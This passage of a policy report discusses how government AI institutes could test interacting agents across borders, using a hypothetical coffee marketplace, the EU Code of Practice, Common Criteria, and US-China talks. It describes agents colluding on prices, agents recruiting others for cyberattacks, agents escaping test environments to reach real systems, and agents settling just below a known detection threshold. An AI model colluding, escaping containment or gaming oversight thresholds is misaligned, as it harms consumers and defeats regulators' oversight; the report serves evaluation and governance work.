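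The three models can be combined. Under Model 1, institutes could agree on a method among themselves and later submit it to SC 42. For the coffee market, a small group of institutes would settle how to measure collusion, while SC 42 would agree on broad terms and message formats from the start. A plan for responding when agents in both the United States and China drive up prices would fit Model 2.

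Later events most resemble Model 1. Nine of the eleven Seoul signatories belong to the Network, as does Kenya. The other two signatories, Germany and Italy, are represented only through the European Union. The members have written shared guidance without waiting for SC 42, but they haven't turned it into a standard, and after the July meeting UK AISI said the work would require continued coordination with standards bodies. Singapore's proposal to SC 42 on testing generative AI is closer to Model 3.

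Model 1 also assumes that its members have similar values and attitudes to risk. That may be less true than it was in 2024. In February 2026 NIST wrote that its AI centre would use the Network's discussions to advocate for US interests as well as good measurement. Members can probably still agree on how to calculate a standard error, but they would find it harder to agree on how much collusion is acceptable.

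### From the institutes to a European regulator

If the regulator is the European Commission's AI Office, it will consider the result under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help companies comply with the Act. The Commission describes the Code as voluntary, and companies can demonstrate compliance in other ways.

The Code's chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers only the most advanced models. It concerns systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models. The chapter's chairs expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

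#### What the Code covers

Samwald and colleagues list several possible sources of systemic risk, including a tendency to collude with other AI systems, miscoordination, conflict, and interactions between systems in general. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (2025), Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz of the Cooperative AI Foundation welcome the Code as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of such interactions.

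The acknowledgement does not by itself require companies to test for collusion. Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Collusion is not one of the four, but a company must consider it as a possible source when it looks for systemic risks, and may conclude that it needs no test.

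A systemic risk has to arise from the most advanced capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, so overpriced coffee would probably not qualify. Collusion among agents that trade electricity might qualify. The selling agents could also run on ordinary models, whose developers the chapter does not cover.

The Code is more useful on what makes an evaluation valid. Samwald and colleagues require three qualities:

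- Internal validity: the result is accurate within the test. The institutes need enough independent runs and have to control for settings such as memory.
- External validity: the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. The institutes should document how the simulation differs from the real coffee market.
- Reproducibility: other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

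Institutes A and B would not have a reproducible result until they explained the gap. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices, from design to documentation, that may promote the same three qualities.

#### What reaches the regulator

A company that signs the chapter sends the AI Office a report on its model by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must include the results of relevant evaluations and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. If the selling agents collude in 10% of runs, five random runs will include no collusion 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The company must also include runs that are important for understanding the risk, but it chooses which ones. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, and probably should for evaluations of interacting agents.

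The uncertainty can get lost too. Institute A's 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.67, but an official who passes it on in a briefing may give only the 0.60. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's institute on the website of the Canadian department ISED, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. In the coffee test, the public could read the method and the overall index, the regulator could read the full logs, and each developer could see where its own agent went wrong.

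The Code helps keep the test scenarios out of developers' training data. Companies promise not to train on external evaluators' test runs without permission, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. An institute that wants to test several companies' agents together could ask them all for the same promises.

Companies have to update their reports when developments materially undermine the external validity of earlier tests. Read literally, this requirement could cover a change to a competitor's agent, since the old simulation may no longer resemble the market. But the company might not know about the change unless the marketplace or the forum tells it.

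The Network's findings could also reach companies through the Code. When companies look for systemic risks, the Code requires them to consider relevant information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, and Samwald and colleagues give the Network as an example. If the AI Office endorsed the Network, a joint finding on collusion could influence companies' risk assessments before any standard existed.

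#### From the Code to European standards

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz wrote in August 2025 that JTC 21 would work on standards to replace the Code by 2027. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a company following a harmonised European standard complies with the duties that standard covers. The Code offers less certainty because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters.

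The timetable for general-purpose models, with the dates for the rules from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), is:

- 10 July 2025: the Commission publishes the Code.
- 2 August 2025: the rules take effect.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers begin.
- 2027: the target for JTC 21 standards to replace the Code.

No replacement appears to have come out yet. A new project on interacting agents would probably miss the target, since ISO's usual 36 months would take it to late 2029. The reporting fields from the coffee test could still go into JTC 21's drafts if someone proposed them soon. The AI Office could act faster by issuing guidance, which the Code's chairs have asked it to do as AI develops. This guidance might also have influence abroad. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code may indicate the norms that will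 shape expectations worldwide.

### Accepting another country's test

A regulator outside Europe may want to use the result without paying to repeat the whole test. That requires an agreed form of conformity assessment, a recognised procedure for checking that a product or organisation meets a standard. It also requires mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's test results or certificates.

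Since 2000, governments have had an arrangement for accepting IT security certificates issued in other countries, based on a shared standard called the Common Criteria. Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* explains that the company seeking a certificate sponsors the evaluation, an accredited and licensed laboratory tests the product, and a national scheme oversees certification under its own rules. Some countries issue certificates and others only accept them, according to Common Criteria India's *International Partners*. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a country that accepts them. A similar arrangement for AI agents would let a country benefit from tests that it could not afford to run.

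The current version of the arrangement, ratified in September 2014, covers only two main kinds of product certificate, according to BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. One kind is based on a collaborative protection profile, a shared set of security requirements for a type of product. Manufacturers, laboratories, governments and academics write these profiles together, according to Common Criteria. Other certificates are recognised only up to level 2 of seven testing levels, though recognition can also cover procedures for fixing flaws.

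Countries therefore trust one another's basic tests, and trust more demanding ones only where they have agreed in detail on what to test. A vision statement on the website of IPA, a Japanese government agency, says that shared profiles should make results comparable, reproducible and affordable without severely affecting products' price or availability. Countries could write a similar profile for agents that sell on a marketplace, specifying the index, the minimum number of runs and the settings to report. They could begin by recognising simple tests, such as whether two order records match, and leave tests for collusion until laboratories can reproduce one another's results.

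A lasting certificate for the agents themselves would work badly. *Common Criteria Evaluation*, a piece of product documentation, acknowledges critics' complaint that even a version of ordinary software can be out of date by the time its certificate arrives. The problem would be much worse for selling agents. If each of four agents has a 10% chance of changing in any month, as assumed earlier, the chance that all four are still the same after a year is 0.6%. The certificate would also cover a particular combination of agents, so one supplier could make it useless by changing its agent.

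Recognising laboratories makes more sense than recognising agents, because a laboratory's methods change more slowly. Each laboratory could run the same group of agents, built on open models that nobody can update remotely, and try to reproduce a known index. If the known index were 0.60, a laboratory that found 0.35 over 30 independent runs would have to explain the difference before other countries accepted its work. Regulators could then accept a recognised laboratory's dated results for the exact versions it tested, and ask for a short repeat test after any significant change. This proposal is an inference from the Common Criteria, and no such scheme appears to exist for interacting agents.

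### From incidents back to the test

Suppose the selling agents pass the test, but six months later cafés notice that all four suppliers raise their prices on the same mornings. The marketplace operator discovers that the agents have all started using the same forecast of coffee prices. The institutes had not included a forecast in the simulation. When they add it, the index rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

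For this to happen, someone has to tell the institutes. Under the Code, companies that sign the safety chapter report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for an initial report runs from the moment a company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
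- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

High coffee prices probably fit none of these. Cafés would be more likely to complain to a competition authority, and the Code has no provision for passing that authority's findings to the institutes that maintain the test. The operator or the authority would need a separate agreement to share them.

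Information can also be lost when companies report an incident. The initial report describes the harm, the events that led to it and the company's model. If four developers each report on their own model, the AI Office receives four partial accounts. It can combine them only if the developers identify the same market and give comparable times. The final report, which includes an analysis of the cause, can arrive up to 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

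In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz also want centralised reporting, as part of the infrastructure for overseeing agents. A common form would let an institute in one country learn from an incident in another. To cover incidents between interacting agents, the form would need space to record several systems, their owners and the order in which the systems acted.

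Incident reports are more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating how often a problem occurs. Twelve reports of sudden price rises could come from a hundred markets or a million, and customers may never notice more skilful collusion. The institutes would need market data to estimate a rate.

Revising the test also makes old and new scores hard to compare. The Network's guidance recommends numbering each version and changing the main number when the design changes significantly. The institutes should also run both versions on the same agents. In this case, doing so shows that adding the forecast raises the score by 0.30, so readers won't mistake the increase for a change in the agents.

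Someone also has to deal with the high prices while the institutes improve the test. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how different organisations would respond together when prevention fails. Each organisation pays for its own preparation, but everyone benefits, so all of them tend to do too little. Part of the evidence comes from climate-game experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where a dangerous threshold lay. AI companies may not behave like the players, but they have similar reasons to wait for one another.

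Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record in advance how they would respond to various scenarios. A public authority would keep the registry and look for gaps, and exercises would test the plans. In the coffee market, the operator might plan to stop trading once the regulator confirms collusion, while the regulator plans to begin investigating only when the operator sends its logs. If the operator's plan doesn't include sending them, the registry would reveal the problem before any café overpaid.

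The registry could start within one country or between two. Mengesha recommends compatible procedures rather than identical ones, because global agreement is unlikely to come in time. For the coffee test, two countries could set different thresholds for stopping trade as long as they used the same index and log format.

Organisations may file plans that they can't or won't carry out, as Mengesha acknowledges. In collusion cases, a supplier that knows the operator will act on price rises of 10% might also instruct its agent to stop at 9%. The registry could reduce this risk by restricting access to the plans. The institutes could also tell the selling agents the threshold in some of their runs and see whether prices settle just below it.

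## Obstacles between jurisdictions

Two countries may be unable to rely on each other's tests even if they use the same collusion index and log format. One may be looking for grounds to fine a company, while the other has promised that company a cooperative exchange. One may classify the test questions as secret. Agents under test may also break into computers in a third country that has not agreed to take part.

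### What governments want from their evaluators

Of the six main public evaluators, only the European one clearly has the power to compel a developer to cooperate. The table's entries for Singapore, Japan and South Korea draw on the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which describes those governments' policies more than their institutes.

| Evaluator | Power over companies | What its government puts first |
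|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | None; relies on voluntary agreements | Helping industry test and secure its systems; US dominance of AI standards |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; relies on voluntary agreements | Evaluating the most advanced models, especially for security risks |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and access, with fines behind the demand | Compliance with the AI Act |
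| Singapore's institute | Apparently none | Practical testing, including a sandbox for generative AI |
| Japan's institute | Apparently none | Promoting AI, with guidelines for business |
| South Korea's institute | Apparently none of its own | Putting the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, into practice |

The United States changed the name and mission of its AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025). Its priorities included voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows American innovation policy. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists two further tasks: guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation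 of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

These tasks put the centre in an awkward position in the Network, where one of its partners is the European office that enforces such regulation.

By November 2026 the US centre for AI safety had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In October, though, the company Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark that it had developed with the centre. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that, under a new arrangement, the centre's staff report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others hope that the connection will bring it more attention and money. Its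 budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

Two governments can use the same hacking test very differently. For example, American and European evaluators might both ask a group of agents to break into a simulated company network.

In the United States, the result would matter under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. National security agencies measure models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. If a model exceeds a classified threshold, they ask its developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

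In Europe, cyberattack is one of the four risks that every company signing the Code's safety chapter must assess. A high score could lead the AI Office to ask for stronger safeguards. American and European officials might also need results from different test runs. Suppose the agents break in on 60% of runs with their safeguards switched off and on 5% with them on. The American agencies would probably look mainly at the 60%, while the AI Office would need both figures to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

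The World Internet Conference recommends that evaluators distinguish a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards. If every report gave both figures, one test could serve both governments. However, the American benchmark and threshold are classified, so the Europeans might receive neither figure.

Secrecy also makes the American result harder to trust within the United States. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluations, since they don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres' checks would probably catch some technical errors, but they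 already work for the agencies they would be checking, and foreign institutes would still be unable to see the test.

### European law and American promises

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to provide access. It can also order the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

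The United States depends much more on consent. The Associated Press reported that the accord six companies signed in September 2026 relies on what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", and that his administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

The June executive order is voluntary for developers too. It explicitly does not authorise licensing or mandatory approval before release, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Officials finalised the order's testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Foreign institutes therefore couldn't tell whether a joint test would duplicate or contradict the American one.

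For interacting agents, the two systems differ less than they seem to. The AI Act describes evaluations of one developer's model, and it is untested whether the Commission could demand access to two rivals' models and connect them in the same test.

#### How a shared result could lead to a fine

The AI Office takes part in the Network's joint tests and also enforces the law. Suppose a developer voluntarily lends an agent to a joint hacking test, and the agent recruits other companies' agents for an attack. The result could contribute to a fine as follows:

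1. The AI Office compares the result with the developer's own risk report, which described such attacks as unlikely.
2. The Commission demands the developer's internal tests. The developer now has to answer, and risks a fine if the answer is misleading.
3. The Commission evaluates the model itself.
4. If it concludes that the developer broke a duty under the Act, for example by failing to assess the risk properly, it can impose a fine.

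The Commission can use the joint result to decide where to look, even though the result is not an offence in itself. This may be enough to deter a company from taking part. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If taking part raised the chance of that fine by one in a thousand, the expected cost would be €600,000. By the earlier estimates, this is about 14 times the computing cost of running all 715 groupings eight times.

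The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and some companies might join a test to show regulators that they take a risk seriously. But a nervous developer could lend its agent to Britain and Singapore on condition that they don't pass the results to Brussels. The Network would then have results that some of its members could not see.

One remedy is to give the AI Office the method and combined results of a joint test but not each company's results, following the Frontier Model Forum's advice to separate voluntary sharing from compulsory reporting. But a regulator can't responsibly ignore a serious danger once it knows about it. If the law barred the Commission from using anything found in a joint test, a company could also disclose its worst problem there to prevent the Commission from using the evidence.

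A narrower protection would be more sensible. The Commission could promise not to fine a company for a problem the company first disclosed through a joint test, provided the company fixes it by an agreed date. The Commission would keep its power to order the fix. This proposal is an inference, and the Commission does not appear to have made such a promise.

### China's position outside the Network

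China is not a member of the Network, but it votes in the same standards committees as many of the Network's members. Since September 2026 it has also had a direct channel to the US government.

At a summit that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the dialogue would meet by November. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

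On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

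Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own account (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). None of the results announced by 20 November appears to include an exchange of test methods.

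The planned US-China incident channel will probably cover only dramatic failures. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggests that one trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel would probably not cover sellers' agents that quietly raise the price of coffee in both countries.

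#### Chinese work on evaluation

Chinese organisations already do a good deal of work that testers elsewhere could use. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance runs a safety benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench. In July 2026 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published the second version of a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. The Chinese government issued guidance on the responsible use of agents in May.

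The World Internet Conference's work comes closest to multi-agent evaluation. Chinese organisations, including Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, contributed most of its November 2026 report, but the British Standards Institution also contributed, and one of the project's leaders works at the University of Cambridge. The report does not represent any government's position. It recommends that developers of multi-agent systems record the agents' identities, their communications and handovers of tasks between them, and that evaluators test the system as a whole. These recommendations are close to what the Network's members would need, though the report doesn't provide a test.

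#### What a test would miss

Suppose three of the ten kinds of agent in the earlier example are Chinese. The other seven can form only 210 of the 715 possible groups of four, so a test without Chinese agents would miss 505 groups, or 71%. Many of these groups may never occur in practice, but nobody outside China has the data to say which ones do.

Testers could fill some of the gap with downloadable Chinese models, but they would still have to guess at local trading habits. For example, a Chinese supplier may sell by the *jin*, a unit of half a kilogram that a foreign tester might never think to include. Chinese testers face a similar problem with closed American agents.

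The World Internet Conference suggests that countries start by exchanging testing methods and running joint evaluations, and gradually explore whether they could recognise each other's results. This may not go far between the United States and China. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations event that September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, VOA reports. The United States wants to keep its lead in AI and China believes it can catch up, so each has a reason to hide what its agents can do.

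On 16 November the US Commerce Department also moved to further limit Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent called Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks "dangerous", according to The Straits Times. A shared test environment on rented computers may become harder to arrange, though the coffee order should not need the most advanced chips. The coffee order is also a better first test with China than hacking because it involves no military secrets.

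### Countries that cannot test for themselves

Ethiopia is a major coffee exporter and has its own calendar, in which 7 March 2026 is the 28th day of Yekatit, the sixth month of 2018. If an Ethiopian exporter began using an AI agent, a buyer's agent might have to handle dates in this calendar, which testers in London or Singapore would be unlikely to include in their tests. Ethiopian testers would immediately think to include them, but they may not have the staff, computers or access to agents they need to run a test.

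The World Internet Conference used public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Only three of them, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are in the World Bank's two lowest income groups. Technical safety and evaluation were among these countries' weakest areas. The assessment may have missed unpublished work, and three countries can't represent all the other poorer countries.

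One remedy in the report is cheap public tools in local languages, with regional training and long-term technical support. The report sensibly proposes judging success by whether people use, maintain and update the tools. But testers also need access to the agents. If a developer has no office in Ethiopia and refuses access, even excellent tools won't help an Ethiopian tester much. The Network could offer more by reserving places in its joint tests for countries like Ethiopia, much as Kenya already contributes tasks based on local fraud.

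Countries outside the Network also have an alternative. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include promoting AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. A second international body could help countries that the Network has left out, or it could develop test methods that are not comparable with the Network's. Its members could reduce that risk by using the same terms and log format from the start.

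### What cannot cross a border

The Canadian institute argues, in UK AISI's summary, that evaluators build trust and make results comparable by clearly stating what a test is for and how it works. It says they should still withhold details that people could misuse or that could end up in a model's training data. These include datasets on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and details of how to get round a model's safeguards.

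An institute's reason for withholding test material affects whether it can safely share that material. A hidden test set of coffee orders is harmless, so an institute could give it to a foreign partner that promises to keep it from developers. A message that turns one company's agent against another's, which may be the main finding of a multi-agent test, is dangerous to share even with an honest partner because someone could steal it.

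Scale AI withholds the questions in its chemistry benchmark to keep them out of models' training, so another country's institute has no way to repeat the test. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company describes 600 questions, many about processes that could produce either useful or harmful substances. It tested roughly 30 models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly.

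If Scale gave a foreign institute 60 of the 600 questions to check, and a model answered half of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points in either direction, compared with 4 for the full set. The institute could detect a large error in the score but not a modest one. It could instead send its own model to the United States for testing, but it would then have to trust the Americans with the model as well as the score.

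#### Personal data

Records of real trade between agents contain information about people. A coffee-buying agent's log, for example, might include a manager's name, phone number and working hours. European law generally allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area only if the destination protects it adequately or the sender arranges suitable safeguards. An institute in Paris therefore can't simply email the logs to one in Nairobi.

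The World Internet Conference proposes exploring "privacy-preserving audits". In one version, a program would analyse each log in the country that holds it and send only totals abroad. The other institute might learn that 41 of 300 orders failed, but not why, because finding the cause requires comparing individual messages. For order forms, it may be better to remove names and phone numbers but keep the dates, quantities and replies. This is harder with long conversations, where personal details can appear anywhere.

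#### Security findings

When testers discover that a message can spread from agent to agent, people in other countries need a warning, but one detailed enough to help them fix the problem may also help someone exploit it. Triolo told VOA that the durability of the US-China channel will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

The World Internet Conference proposes that governments agree in advance on which parts of an incident report are public and which are confidential. They could then warn everyone that an attack exists and give the technical details only to the companies that can fix it. This works best if governments want the problem fixed, but an intelligence agency that finds a weakness in a rival country's AI agents may prefer to keep it secret and use it.

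### Tests that reached real computers

In 2026, agents under test or in training repeatedly reached computers outside their test environments. Apart from the attack on Hugging Face, UK AISI identified 122 test runs in which agents reached real systems. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The portal belonged to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The cases vary in seriousness, and 122 is the number of runs, not the number of victims.

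#### Who has to tell whom

The existing rules leave gaps when a test in one country affects another. Companies that sign the European Code's safety chapter report serious incidents to the AI Office. The American guidance on incidents during training and evaluation is voluntary, and the US-China channel concerns only those two governments. In a case like Australia's, no international rule appears to settle whether the developer, its government or the Network should inform the affected country.

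The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for sharing warnings across borders in only seven of the 24 countries it covered, and for reporting incidents and near misses in only six. Both countries have arrangements for sharing warnings in only 21 of the 276 possible pairs, or 8%. A government without a formal arrangement can still contact another government, but it may not know whom to contact there.

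The report recommends specialist contacts in each country, common reporting fields and deadlines. Triolo argues that the United States and China first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then agree on when to notify each other. This order makes sense because a government can't pass on an incident it never heard about. But a warning can also look like an admission of fault, so a company that expects a lawsuit, or a government that expects a diplomatic dispute, may wait until it is certain what happened. By then, the agents could have done more damage.

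#### Who is liable

Suppose a British institute hosts a test between an American company's buying agent and a South Korean company's selling agent. The agents find a way onto the internet and damage the records of a coffee exporter in Kenya. The exporter could blame the institute for leaving a connection open, either developer for building an agent that used it, or all three. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this kind of difficulty a "problem of many hands" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025).

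Criminal law may not help the exporter much. The June executive order directs the US Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The order relies on existing criminal laws, which may be a poor fit for a test accident in which nobody meant to break into anything.

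The World Internet Conference proposes basing responsibility on who actually controls the models, their permissions and the settings in which people use them. In this example, the British institute controlled the internet connection, so it would probably bear much of the responsibility. The principle is harder to apply if the agents found a route that nobody knew existed, since nobody can be said to have controlled it.

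The three parties could agree before the test on who will notify a victim, within how many hours, and who will pay. That would at least keep them from arguing while the damage spreads. The agreement would not bind the Kenyan exporter, who could still sue all three, though the British institute might claim immunity as part of a foreign government.

#### Keeping the agents in

Preventing such damage would be better. Tomašev and colleagues propose separating markets of AI agents from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved connections, and people would check their actions before the actions could affect the real world. The proposal is meant for future markets, but the same controls would suit a test.

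People can't check every action when hundreds of agents work at once, so tests would rely heavily on technical barriers, which also make them less realistic. A closed simulation can't show how a buyer's agent would choose a supplier on the open web, where it might meet untested agents.

Isolation also conflicts with the earlier remedy for trade secrets, in which companies keep their agents on their own servers. The neutral host needs a connection to each company, possibly in several countries, and each connection is another possible way for the agents to escape. For the coffee order, the host could let through only short forms with fixed fields. A test of open-ended negotiation needs free text, which is much harder to filter, so the companies may have to let the host run their agents in a closed laboratory.
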